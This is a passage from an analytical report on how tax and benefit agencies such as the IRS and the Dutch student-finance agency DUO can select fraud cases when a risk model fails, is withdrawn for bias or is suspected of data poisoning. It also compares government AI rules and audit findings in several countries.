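The figure for fixed rules assumes 12% precision, compared with the 10% assumed for simple checks in the previous section, because rules that staff have prepared and tested in advance should do a little better. Real precision could be much higher or lower. In 2002 the IRS's Fraud Detection Centers screened 1.94 million returns and found 81,486 false ones, or 4.2%. In 2005 they screened about a quarter as many and found 132,945, or 26%. Better selection probably explains part of the increase, but the kinds of fraud may also have changed.

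Fixed rules are quick to apply and easy to explain. One of the IRS's emergency measures in early 2006 was to stop refunds to prisoners, which required no risk score. But such a rule also delays refunds that prisoners are owed. Rules can also fail because of simple programming errors. In a later audit, TIGTA found that the Return Review Program had failed to select 278 returns for fraud checks, even though they were marked as coming from people who had been in prison all year. Those returns claimed $404,926 in refunds.

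Rules are also easier to evade than a model with hundreds of trees. A rule that compares stated wages with the employer's report would miss the worker in the earlier example, who lied only about her expenses. A second rule that flags expenses above a set limit would catch her only until she learned the limit.

Reviewers cannot rely on their own judgement for the first stage of selection, because the agency receives 100,000 claims a day. If they spent one minute on each, they would use 1,667 of their 2,000 working hours and have time for only 333 full reviews. But they can choose cases from a shortlist produced by rules, and an experienced reviewer may recognise a new scheme that no rule covers.

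The agency could combine methods by choosing 1,900 of its 2,000 daily cases by rules and 100 at random. It would find about 229 frauds a day instead of 240, a loss of about $33,000. But even a fraudster who knew every rule would face a small risk of review, and the random cases would show roughly how much fraud the rules were missing. This trade-off seems reasonable for an outage of more than a few days.

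### When each case takes twice as long

These figures are based on reviewers working at their normal speed of eight cases a day. That is optimistic, because a model can show reviewers which entries look suspicious, and without it they may have to search several databases by hand.

If each case takes twice as long, the 250 reviewers can finish only 1,000 cases a day. When a cases arrive each day and reviewers finish c of them, the backlog after d days is

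B = (a − c) × d

If 2,000 cases arrive each working day and reviewers finish 1,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. It reaches 10,000 after ten working days and 100,000 by the end of a season of 100 working days.

Restoring the model does not clear the backlog. Reviewers return to 2,000 cases a day, but 2,000 new ones also arrive each day, so the 10,000 old cases from a two-week outage remain. If reviewers work 10% overtime, they can clear an extra 200 a day, so the delays would last another 50 working days, or ten weeks.

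The agency can avoid the backlog by selecting only 1,000 claims a day, but over a season the fixed rules would then find 12,000 frauds instead of 24,000. The agency would pay out another $36 million in fraudulent refunds as a result. Borrowing staff from other departments could help, provided they already know how to examine a claim.

The IRS faced this choice in 2007, even though its system was working again. TIGTA estimated that the number of potentially fraudulent returns had risen by 70% in a year, and the IRS had enough staff to work only 48.7% of them. It concentrated on returns with large refunds and high scores, which kept more than 500,000 potentially fraudulent returns out of the screening process. This was a defensible way to use scarce staff, but a shortage of reviewers can be expensive with or without a model. TIGTA estimated that the IRS missed $742 million that year.

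A fallback also needs a reliable list of cases so that none go missing. TIGTA checked 55,701 paper returns that the Return Review Program had selected in 2017 and found that 1,033 were missing from the case-management system, so nobody was working on them. At the same rate, the invented agency would lose about 3,700 of its 200,000 cases. Even more might well go missing from an emergency spreadsheet shared by 250 reviewers. Staff should number each case when they select it and compare the list with the finished reviews at the end of each day.

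### Holding payments

A payment hold keeps the money with the agency until somebody has reviewed the claim. This gives reviewers more time but makes claimants wait. When rules have a precision of 12%, 88 of every 100 people whose payments the agency holds have done nothing fraudulent. In the ten-day example, the backlog of 10,000 cases would include 8,800 honest claimants. If each is owed $3,000, they are waiting for a total of $26.4 million.

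The IRS has frozen some refunds for too long and released others too readily. Before 2006 it froze refunds over suspected fraud without notifying the taxpayers, in some cases for several years. It then limited how long a freeze could last, and the inspector general's office found that this led to the release of nearly $15.9 million in potentially fraudulent refunds, according to Government Executive's *IRS cites lack of resources to review potential fraud cases* (2007). George acknowledged that Congress had been right to object to the freezes but said that "the IRS overreacted".

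That is a small sum beside the estimated $894 million lost in 2006 to the missing system and the other causes, so it does not seem a strong argument for returning to indefinite freezes. An agency can set a deadline and still decide carefully what happens when the deadline arrives.

With 2,000 holds and 1,000 reviews a day, half of the held claims will reach their deadline unreviewed, so the order of review matters. Suppose half of the held claims are for $5,000 and half for $1,000, with 12% of each group fraudulent. If reviewers take claims in random order, they stop about $360,000 of fraud a day. If they take the larger claims first, they stop $600,000, and the agency releases only $120,000 in fraudulent claims.

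The agency should tell claimants about a hold on the day it begins, explain how to send documents, and state the latest date for a decision. When that date arrives, the agency could pay smaller claims automatically. For a large claim, a senior official could extend the hold once, giving written reasons. Without a deadline, reviewers have little reason to finish difficult cases.

### Checks after payment

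An agency can also pay claims on time and examine some of them later. This avoids delaying payments to honest claimants, but organised groups move money quickly. Over ten working days, the invented agency's fixed rules would miss 3,600 more frauds than its model would, and these additional frauds would be worth $10.8 million. If later checks found them all and the agency recovered a fifth of the money, it would get back about $2.2 million.

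Some checks may be justified even when the money cannot be recovered, because confirming a fraud corrects a false label and gives investigators a bank account or address to look for in new claims.

Before deciding whether to recover payments, an agency should estimate how much it paid on fraudulent claims. The IRS told Senate staff that it did not plan to recover the fraudulent refunds of 2006 because it believed they came to only about $200 million. TIGTA later estimated more than four times that amount. A random sample of the paid claims would have been a better basis for the decision than the early totals the IRS had.

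### What replaced the risk profile at DUO

Agencies also withdraw selection systems because they are unfair or unlawful. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, has worked without its old system since June 2023. The agency currently pays students who live away from their parents an extra €2,300 a year, and some students falsely claim to have moved out.

DUO previously selected students for checks in two steps. A computer gave each student risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and placed the student in one of six risk categories. Officials then went through the list and decided who should receive a home visit. The scoring was closer to a set of fixed rules than to the machine-learning models described in earlier sections.

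In June 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The education minister told parliament in a written answer that he had stopped the selection process and instructed DUO to check only a random sample until further notice (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful, according to Computable.

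Random selection was easy to introduce because it required no data on past fraud, but it has lasted much longer than an emergency measure should. *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), the education ministry's progress report, says that DUO still selects students at random and hopes to introduce a new process during the 2026/27 academic year.

The ministry describes the new process as a ladder that starts with the least intrusive measures. DUO first tries to prevent false claims. It now mentions the checks on the application screen, because research for the ministry found that students knew too little about them. It then asks for written proof, such as a rental contract. In a pilot with randomly chosen students, a large share sent the proof, and an evaluation found that students appreciated this kind of check. The ministry is still deciding what to do when documents leave doubt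 or a student refuses to cooperate.

A letter asking for one document could suit other agencies during an outage. It takes less staff time than a full investigation and gives an honest claimant a simple way to resolve the matter. It would work less well against organised groups, which can forge a contract, so officials need to verify some documents with the landlord or employer who supposedly issued them.

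DUO is also working on a new risk-based model, but the ministry says there is not enough clean, reliable data from past checks to validate one. Three years of random checks have evidently not solved this problem. An agency that expects to need a new model should decide on the first day of an outage which outcomes to record and how many random cases it needs.

In June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The commission argued that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce unlawful distinctions. If the government follows this advice, DUO may keep the replacement for its old system permanently instead of building another model.

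### Officials can be more biased than the score

Evidence from DUO suggests that human selection is not a safe alternative to a discredited model. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, summarises a study by Algorithm Audit. The computer had rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and officials had selected them for home visits six times as often.

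If the sixfold difference covers both steps, the officials roughly tripled a gap the scores had already created. The study found no sign that individual officials were deliberately biased. The minister suggests the work instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student housing from home visits. Students of Dutch origin may have been more likely to live in student housing, though the letter does not say so.

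The scoring rules were also flawed. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and a later analysis of them found that age and type of education predicted misuse too poorly to justify using them. Distance from the parents' home had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and for students in higher education. DUO could have discovered this years earlier if it had evaluated the rules properly.

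Unfair selection can also make genuine evidence of fraud unusable. In October 2024 a Dutch court overturned one of DUO's decisions because the evidence came from a discriminatory selection process. The minister expected other cases to end the same way and decided to reverse all the penalties and repayment demands that had resulted from that process since 2012. The reversal affects about 10,000 students and will cost more than €47 million, excluding administration. The government accepts that some of the money will go to people who did commit fraud.

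The government has since set aside a further €80 million for damages, half of it for administration, according to Punt.'s *Door DUO gediscrimineerde studenten krijgen schadevergoeding tot 2.000 euro* (2026). Students who had to repay money or pay a fine can receive €2,000. About 12,000 others can receive €500 because inspectors visited them after the same unfair selection, but without financial consequences.

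An agency should test officials' choices during an outage as carefully as it would test a model. Reviewers could choose from a shortlist that hides names and places of birth, and record a reason for each choice. Each week an analyst could compare the people they selected with a random sample of claimants. A large difference between groups would be a reason to check the reviewers' instructions before they affected thousands of cases, though it would not prove discrimination.

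Random selection avoids bias in who gets checked, but it does not prevent mistakes in the check itself. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch education minister noted that students chosen at random could still win an appeal. Claimants need the same right to reply and to appeal whichever method selected them.

### Keeping the fallback independent of the attack

An agency that switches off its model because it suspects poisoning has to check whether the substitute relies on the same false records.

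| Basis for selection | Who could have corrupted it |
|---|---|
| Past fraud labels | An insider who can edit outcomes |
| Warning signs copied from the model | Anybody who poisoned the model |
| Employers' original wage reports | A front company |
| Bank accounts shared by several claims | A group that opens more accounts |
| Random draw | Someone who can alter the draw or its record |

The most dangerous fallback rules are those that developers derived from the suspect model. If the model learned to give low scores to claims with a certain mark, rules based on its highest-scoring claims will probably miss the marked claims too. Drawing rules from several unrelated sources makes it less likely that one attacker has corrupted them all.

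Reviewers may also lose access to the usual databases, especially if investigators have to isolate a network. The agency can keep a recent read-only copy of wage reports, payment records and past decisions on a separate system. It should also print the rules, the contact list and a simple case form. Paper is adequate for recording the 1,000 or 2,000 claims that reviewers examine a day, though it would be useless for all 100,000.

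### Protecting people who cannot wait

Ordering cases by the amount of money at risk can leave a poor claimant at the back of the queue because her claim is small. A fallback plan therefore also has to account for the harm delay would cause.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 people selected each day show that they cannot pay for rent, food or medicine without the money. The agency could pay each of them $500 immediately and review the rest of the claim within two working days. If 12% of these claims are fraudulent, the agency would lose $6,000 a day on the advances. More fraudsters would soon claim hardship, but even if all 240 in the day's selection succeeded, the agency would lose $120,000, compared with $720,000 if it paid their claims in full.

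A full exemption is simpler but easier to exploit. DUO excludes several groups of vulnerable students from its random checks. An exemption works best when an agency can use its own or another agency's records to confirm that a person belongs to an exempt group, without asking for new documents.

### Staff skills and drills

Reviewers who have worked only from a model's suggestions may find it hard to examine a claim without them. The agency can maintain their skills by using the fallback rules to choose 2% of cases, or 4,000 a season, while the model is running. Reviewers would handle these cases without seeing the risk score.

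At 12% precision, these reviews would find 480 frauds. The same number of average cases from the model would yield 1,200, so the agency would miss at most 720 frauds, worth about $2.2 million. The actual loss should be lower, because the agency can skip the model's lowest-scoring cases rather than average ones. The loss would still be substantial, and a smaller agency might choose fewer cases.

The practice cases also let managers measure the rules' precision instead of guessing it. If the true precision were 12%, a sample of 4,000 cases would normally give an estimate between 11% and 13%. Managers could then use that estimate in the previous section's formula for deciding whether to stop a suspect model. They would also find out before an emergency if the rules found fraud in only 4% of cases.

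A drill tests the parts of the plan that practice cases do not. Once a year, before the filing season, 25 reviewers could work for a day with the model and its databases switched off. They would select cases by the printed rules, use the read-only records, send hold notices to a test address and record everything on the emergency list. If the drill used 200 real claims, it would cause the agency to miss about 36 frauds, a loss of $108,000. Using recent claims whose outcomes the agency already knows would take only staff time.

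The most important measurement is how long each case takes. If the reviewers finish 100 cases instead of 200, a real outage would create the backlog calculated above, and the agency can arrange extra staff or lower the number of holds in advance. An observer should also count missing cases and note each time someone had to ask for a password or permission. The agency can then fix these problems and repeat the failed parts before the season starts.

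## What the rules require and what auditors have found

Rules on government AI usually require agencies to test and monitor their models, but few mention deliberate attacks, and even fewer require a fallback procedure. Audits suggest that agencies already struggle with more basic tasks, such as listing their models and recording how they checked the data.

### The EU AI Act covers benefits more clearly than tax

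The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct legal rule on these attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err (evasion). The article does not prescribe a particular test, but a developer could hardly show that a model resists these attacks without testing it against some of them.

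Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after launch to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Undetected fraud that returns to the training data labelled "legitimate" seems to create such a loop. However, lawyers could dispute whether a model that an agency retrains once a year "continues to learn".

The provisions on fallback are weaker. Article 15 allows developers to use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but does not require them. Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but does not specify a replacement. A benefits agency could therefore have to stop using its model without these articles having required it to prepare another way of selecting claims.

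The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A model that flags benefit claims for fraud probably falls into this category. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an official's assessment, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as models that score individuals for fraud risk normally do.

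There is no equivalent entry for tax. The Act's preamble adds that systems meant for the administrative work of tax authorities should not count as law-enforcement systems, another high-risk category. The same program could therefore fall under Article 15 when it scores housing-benefit claims but not when it scores tax refunds. A benefit paid through the tax system, such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit, would be hard to classify.

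The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, an agency can write the requirements of Article 15 into its contracts with suppliers.

### Random checks and secrecy in German tax law

Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need further checks. It sets four minimum conditions:

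- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the cases that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to choose cases for full examination themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The section makes random audits compulsory, though it does not mention attacks. Officials who choose some cases themselves also stay in practice. However, the section is not a fallback rule, because it requires no plan for when the system is unavailable.

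The law does not specify how many random cases are enough. If the invented agency from earlier sections audited only 500 unflagged claims at random, it would expect to find two frauds and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

Section 88(5) also forbids the authorities to publish details of the system if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This ban on publication does not by itself stop an auditor from examining the system. The Dutch government went further in the SyRI case by withholding the risk indicators from the judges.

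### US rules depend on whether a model is "high-impact"

The main US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies as government policy, but it is not a statute. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

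Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, with data quality as part of that assessment, and monitor them once they are in use. They must also provide an appropriate fail-safe where practicable, which could be as simple as a way to switch the model off. The memorandum does not require tests for poisoning or evasion, and at most it implies a need for a manual procedure for choosing claims.

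A selection model can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision on each flagged claim, because no official examines the unflagged claims before payment.

US policy has also changed quickly. GAO reports that the IRS issued interim AI policies in May 2024 under an executive order that the government rescinded in January 2025. The IRS issued new interim policy in March 2025 and updated it in February 2026 to include OMB's guidance. Staff may find it hard to know which tests they have to document after three versions in 21 months.

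### Canada's continuity requirement

Canada has had the clearest fallback rule, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive binds most federal institutions and sorts automated systems into four impact levels. Before an amendment in June 2025, it required departments to prepare recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a system was unavailable, except at Level I, the lowest.

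The directive leaves less room than the US memorandum to exclude selection models. It applies even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct among the decisions the directive covers.

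The same review proposed deleting the continuity requirement because the government's general security policy already covered continuity. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording that dropped both the requirement and the levels at which it applied. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as greater transparency, stronger accountability, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The summary does not mention continuity, so it does not show whether the requirement survived.

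The secretariat's reasoning implies that departments would still need continuity plans under the general security policy. But a general plan for computer failures may cover only how to restart the servers, while an agency without its fraud model also needs rules for choosing which 2,000 claims to examine each day.

Even the old clause covered only unavailable systems. A poisoned model is usually still running, so a department could comply fully and still have no rule for when to stop it.

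### What Canada requires for data and testing

Before the amendment, the directive required departments to keep data traceable and protected, check its accuracy, and assess security risks during development. They had to test the data and the model before launch for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. They also had to monitor the system on a schedule to guard against "unintentional outcomes". An attacker intends the outcomes of an attack, so a department could overlook attacks unless it read the general security clause broadly.

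The 2024 proposal would add tests for accuracy and require departments to record complaints and overrides by officials, then use these records to find and correct problems. Overrides can reveal a surge in false flags, so recording them would help against attacks, even though the proposal does not mention attacks.

The directive also gives the government the right to access and test a supplier's software if a specific audit, investigation or court case requires it. Outside parties may do this work with the government's permission. A routine penetration test may not qualify, so a department should include one in the supplier's contract.

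Under the proposal, when a system at Level II or above contributes to a refusal, the department would have to explain the main factors behind the system's output, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights". These details would make a fraud model easier to copy, which could help fraudsters. German tax law takes nearly the opposite approach. Requiring explanations only for systems that determine whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, and not for those that select people for fraud checks, would avoid most of the problem.

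### How Canada scores the risk

Departments must complete a questionnaire to determine a system's impact level. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 questions about countermeasures worth up to 75.

The secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains two risk questions directly relevant to attacks and fallback. The first is whether a department has a non-automated alternative planned and available in case the system is out of use for an extended period. The second is whether the system is at "heightened risk" of exploitation by malicious actors, such as fraud for financial gain. In a 2024 draft, the second question was only whether the system could be a target. A department should answer yes to either version for a fraud-detection model.

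The question about an alternative does not require a department to have one. A department that answers "no" discloses a weakness, but that answer alone does not stop it from launching the system.

The scoring can also reward countermeasures that do nothing against attacks. Suppose a fraud model scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (51% to 75%). If the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for countermeasures, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The countermeasures concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department could therefore move to a lower level, with lighter requirements, without testing whether somebody could fool its model.

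Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which creates another odd incentive. A department that has never considered whether criminals might target its system could receive a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found that they might. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until somebody investigates them.

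Departments must publish their final results, which should let outsiders check which systems have a non-automated alternative, at least on paper. Few other rules produce any public evidence about fallback procedures.

### Voluntary standards are more specific

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, covers much of what the binding rules leave out. Under the code, developers should have their systems security-tested before release, ideally by independent testers with relevant skills. Organisations that run AI systems should analyse their logs for signs of problems such as drift and data poisoning. They should also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and make sure they can restore a known good state.

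The code is voluntary. In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on it. That makes it easier for an agency to write the requirements into a contract, which then binds the supplier that accepts them. The code covers restoring a known good model but not working without one, so it does not replace a manual procedure.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published an AI technical standard in 2025 that also covers business continuity and rollback. It is written for government agencies and applies to a system from design to retirement, so it suits a government fraud model better than a general cybersecurity code does.

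### Where the rules require a fallback

| Rule | Status | Data integrity | Attack testing | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Measures against poisoning | Implied by the duty to resist attacks | Required | Backup plans optional |
| Germany's section 88(5) | Binding on tax offices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Random cases and regular reviews | Implied at most |
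| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding policy for federal agencies | Part of the impact assessment | General testing only | Required for high-impact AI | Fail-safe where practicable |
| Canada's directive before June 2025 | Binding policy for federal institutions | Traceable, protected and accurate data | Bias tests and a security assessment | Required | Continuity plans above the lowest level |
| UK code | Voluntary | Measures to protect data and models | Security testing | Log analysis | Recovery plans for attacks on AI |

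Only the Canadian text expressly required continuity plans for automated decision systems, but it did not require departments to have staff ready to select cases by hand. An agency that wants a workable fallback will have to set its own standard, including how many cases reviewers must be able to handle and how often they practise.

### IRS checks without records

Auditors have found that the IRS does not always document its work. In September 2026, TIGTA reported on five of the agency's AI uses. One had documents describing numerous testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

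The finding concerns checks on the quality and suitability of data. IRS managers told TIGTA that staff had completed these checks, so the finding does not show that the IRS skipped them. The managers also acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

Poisoning would be harder to detect if an agency kept no record of how it checked its training data. Suppose staff at the invented agency compare the training labels with payment records in June and find that 2% disagree. In December, another analyst finds that 4% disagree. Without a record of how the first check worked, the agency cannot tell whether an insider has changed labels or the second analyst used a stricter method.

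Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. If TIGTA had picked them at random, the true share of undocumented uses could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. The result is still a bad sign because these were basic checks that staff said they had carried out.

TIGTA also told the IRS to follow OMB's risk-management requirements for high-impact AI. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has hundreds of AI uses and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already adopted those on data quality. FedScoop reports that the IRS gave November 2026 as the date for completing impact assessments of high-impact systems already in use, which means it will have used them without finished assessments for at least part of the year.

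### An incomplete list and fewer staff

An agency cannot test or roll back a model that its security staff do not know about, so an accurate inventory serves security as well as administration. GAO reported that the IRS listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Seventy-seven of the 126 were still in development. Some of the growth came from finding older projects, but the IRS had started 84 of the 126 within the previous three years.

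GAO found that the list omitted several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. One project to identify possible insider threats began in November 2022 but was not listed until June 2025, 31 months later. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the project would benefit the agency. In an emergency, managers cannot judge what they would lose by stopping a model if nobody has recorded what it achieves.

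The IRS also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, full-time or part-time, amid the staff cuts of 2025, officials in its research and analytics group told GAO. That group oversees the AI inventory and the data warehouse used for compliance work, FedScoop reports, and its managers had not prioritised documentation. When experienced staff leave, written records are often the only way for their successors to learn how a model should behave. Neither audit establishes that the departures caused the missing documents.

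IRS officials said they had not identified the skills the agency needs for AI or made a plan to fill the gaps, although they expect to use more AI. GAO made eight recommendations, including a workforce plan and quality checks on the inventory, and the IRS agreed to all of them. If the workforce plan covers only people who build new models, the agency could still lack staff who can investigate a corrupted model or select claims without it.

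### Audits in other countries

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The requirements included IT controls such as limits on who can access a system, so the audit covered one of the main routes for tampering with data. In 2025, the Australian National Audit Office judged the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI to be only partly effective.

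These reviews and the IRS audits covered different things, so their results do not show which country protects its models best. An agency with complete documents and good governance might still have a model that approves any claim with $12,500 of invented work expenses.

### What the auditors did not test

GAO examined how the IRS uses AI, how changes in resources could affect that work, whether its inventory is accurate, and how it manages its AI investments. TIGTA's findings on testing concerned records of data checks. Because none of these audits was designed to attack a model, they cannot support a claim that IRS fraud models are either resistant or unusually vulnerable to poisoning or evasion.

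GAO counted 126 AI uses at the IRS, which had marked 65 of them as too sensitive for public reporting or as exempt research projects. Journalists and researchers may therefore not even know that a model exists, and auditors may be the only outsiders who can find out.

An auditor could leave the attacks to others. She could ask for the agency's latest penetration test, choose 20 of the false claims that the model had caught, and watch staff resubmit them to an isolated copy of the model. She could then ask reviewers to select and examine a day's claims with the model switched off.
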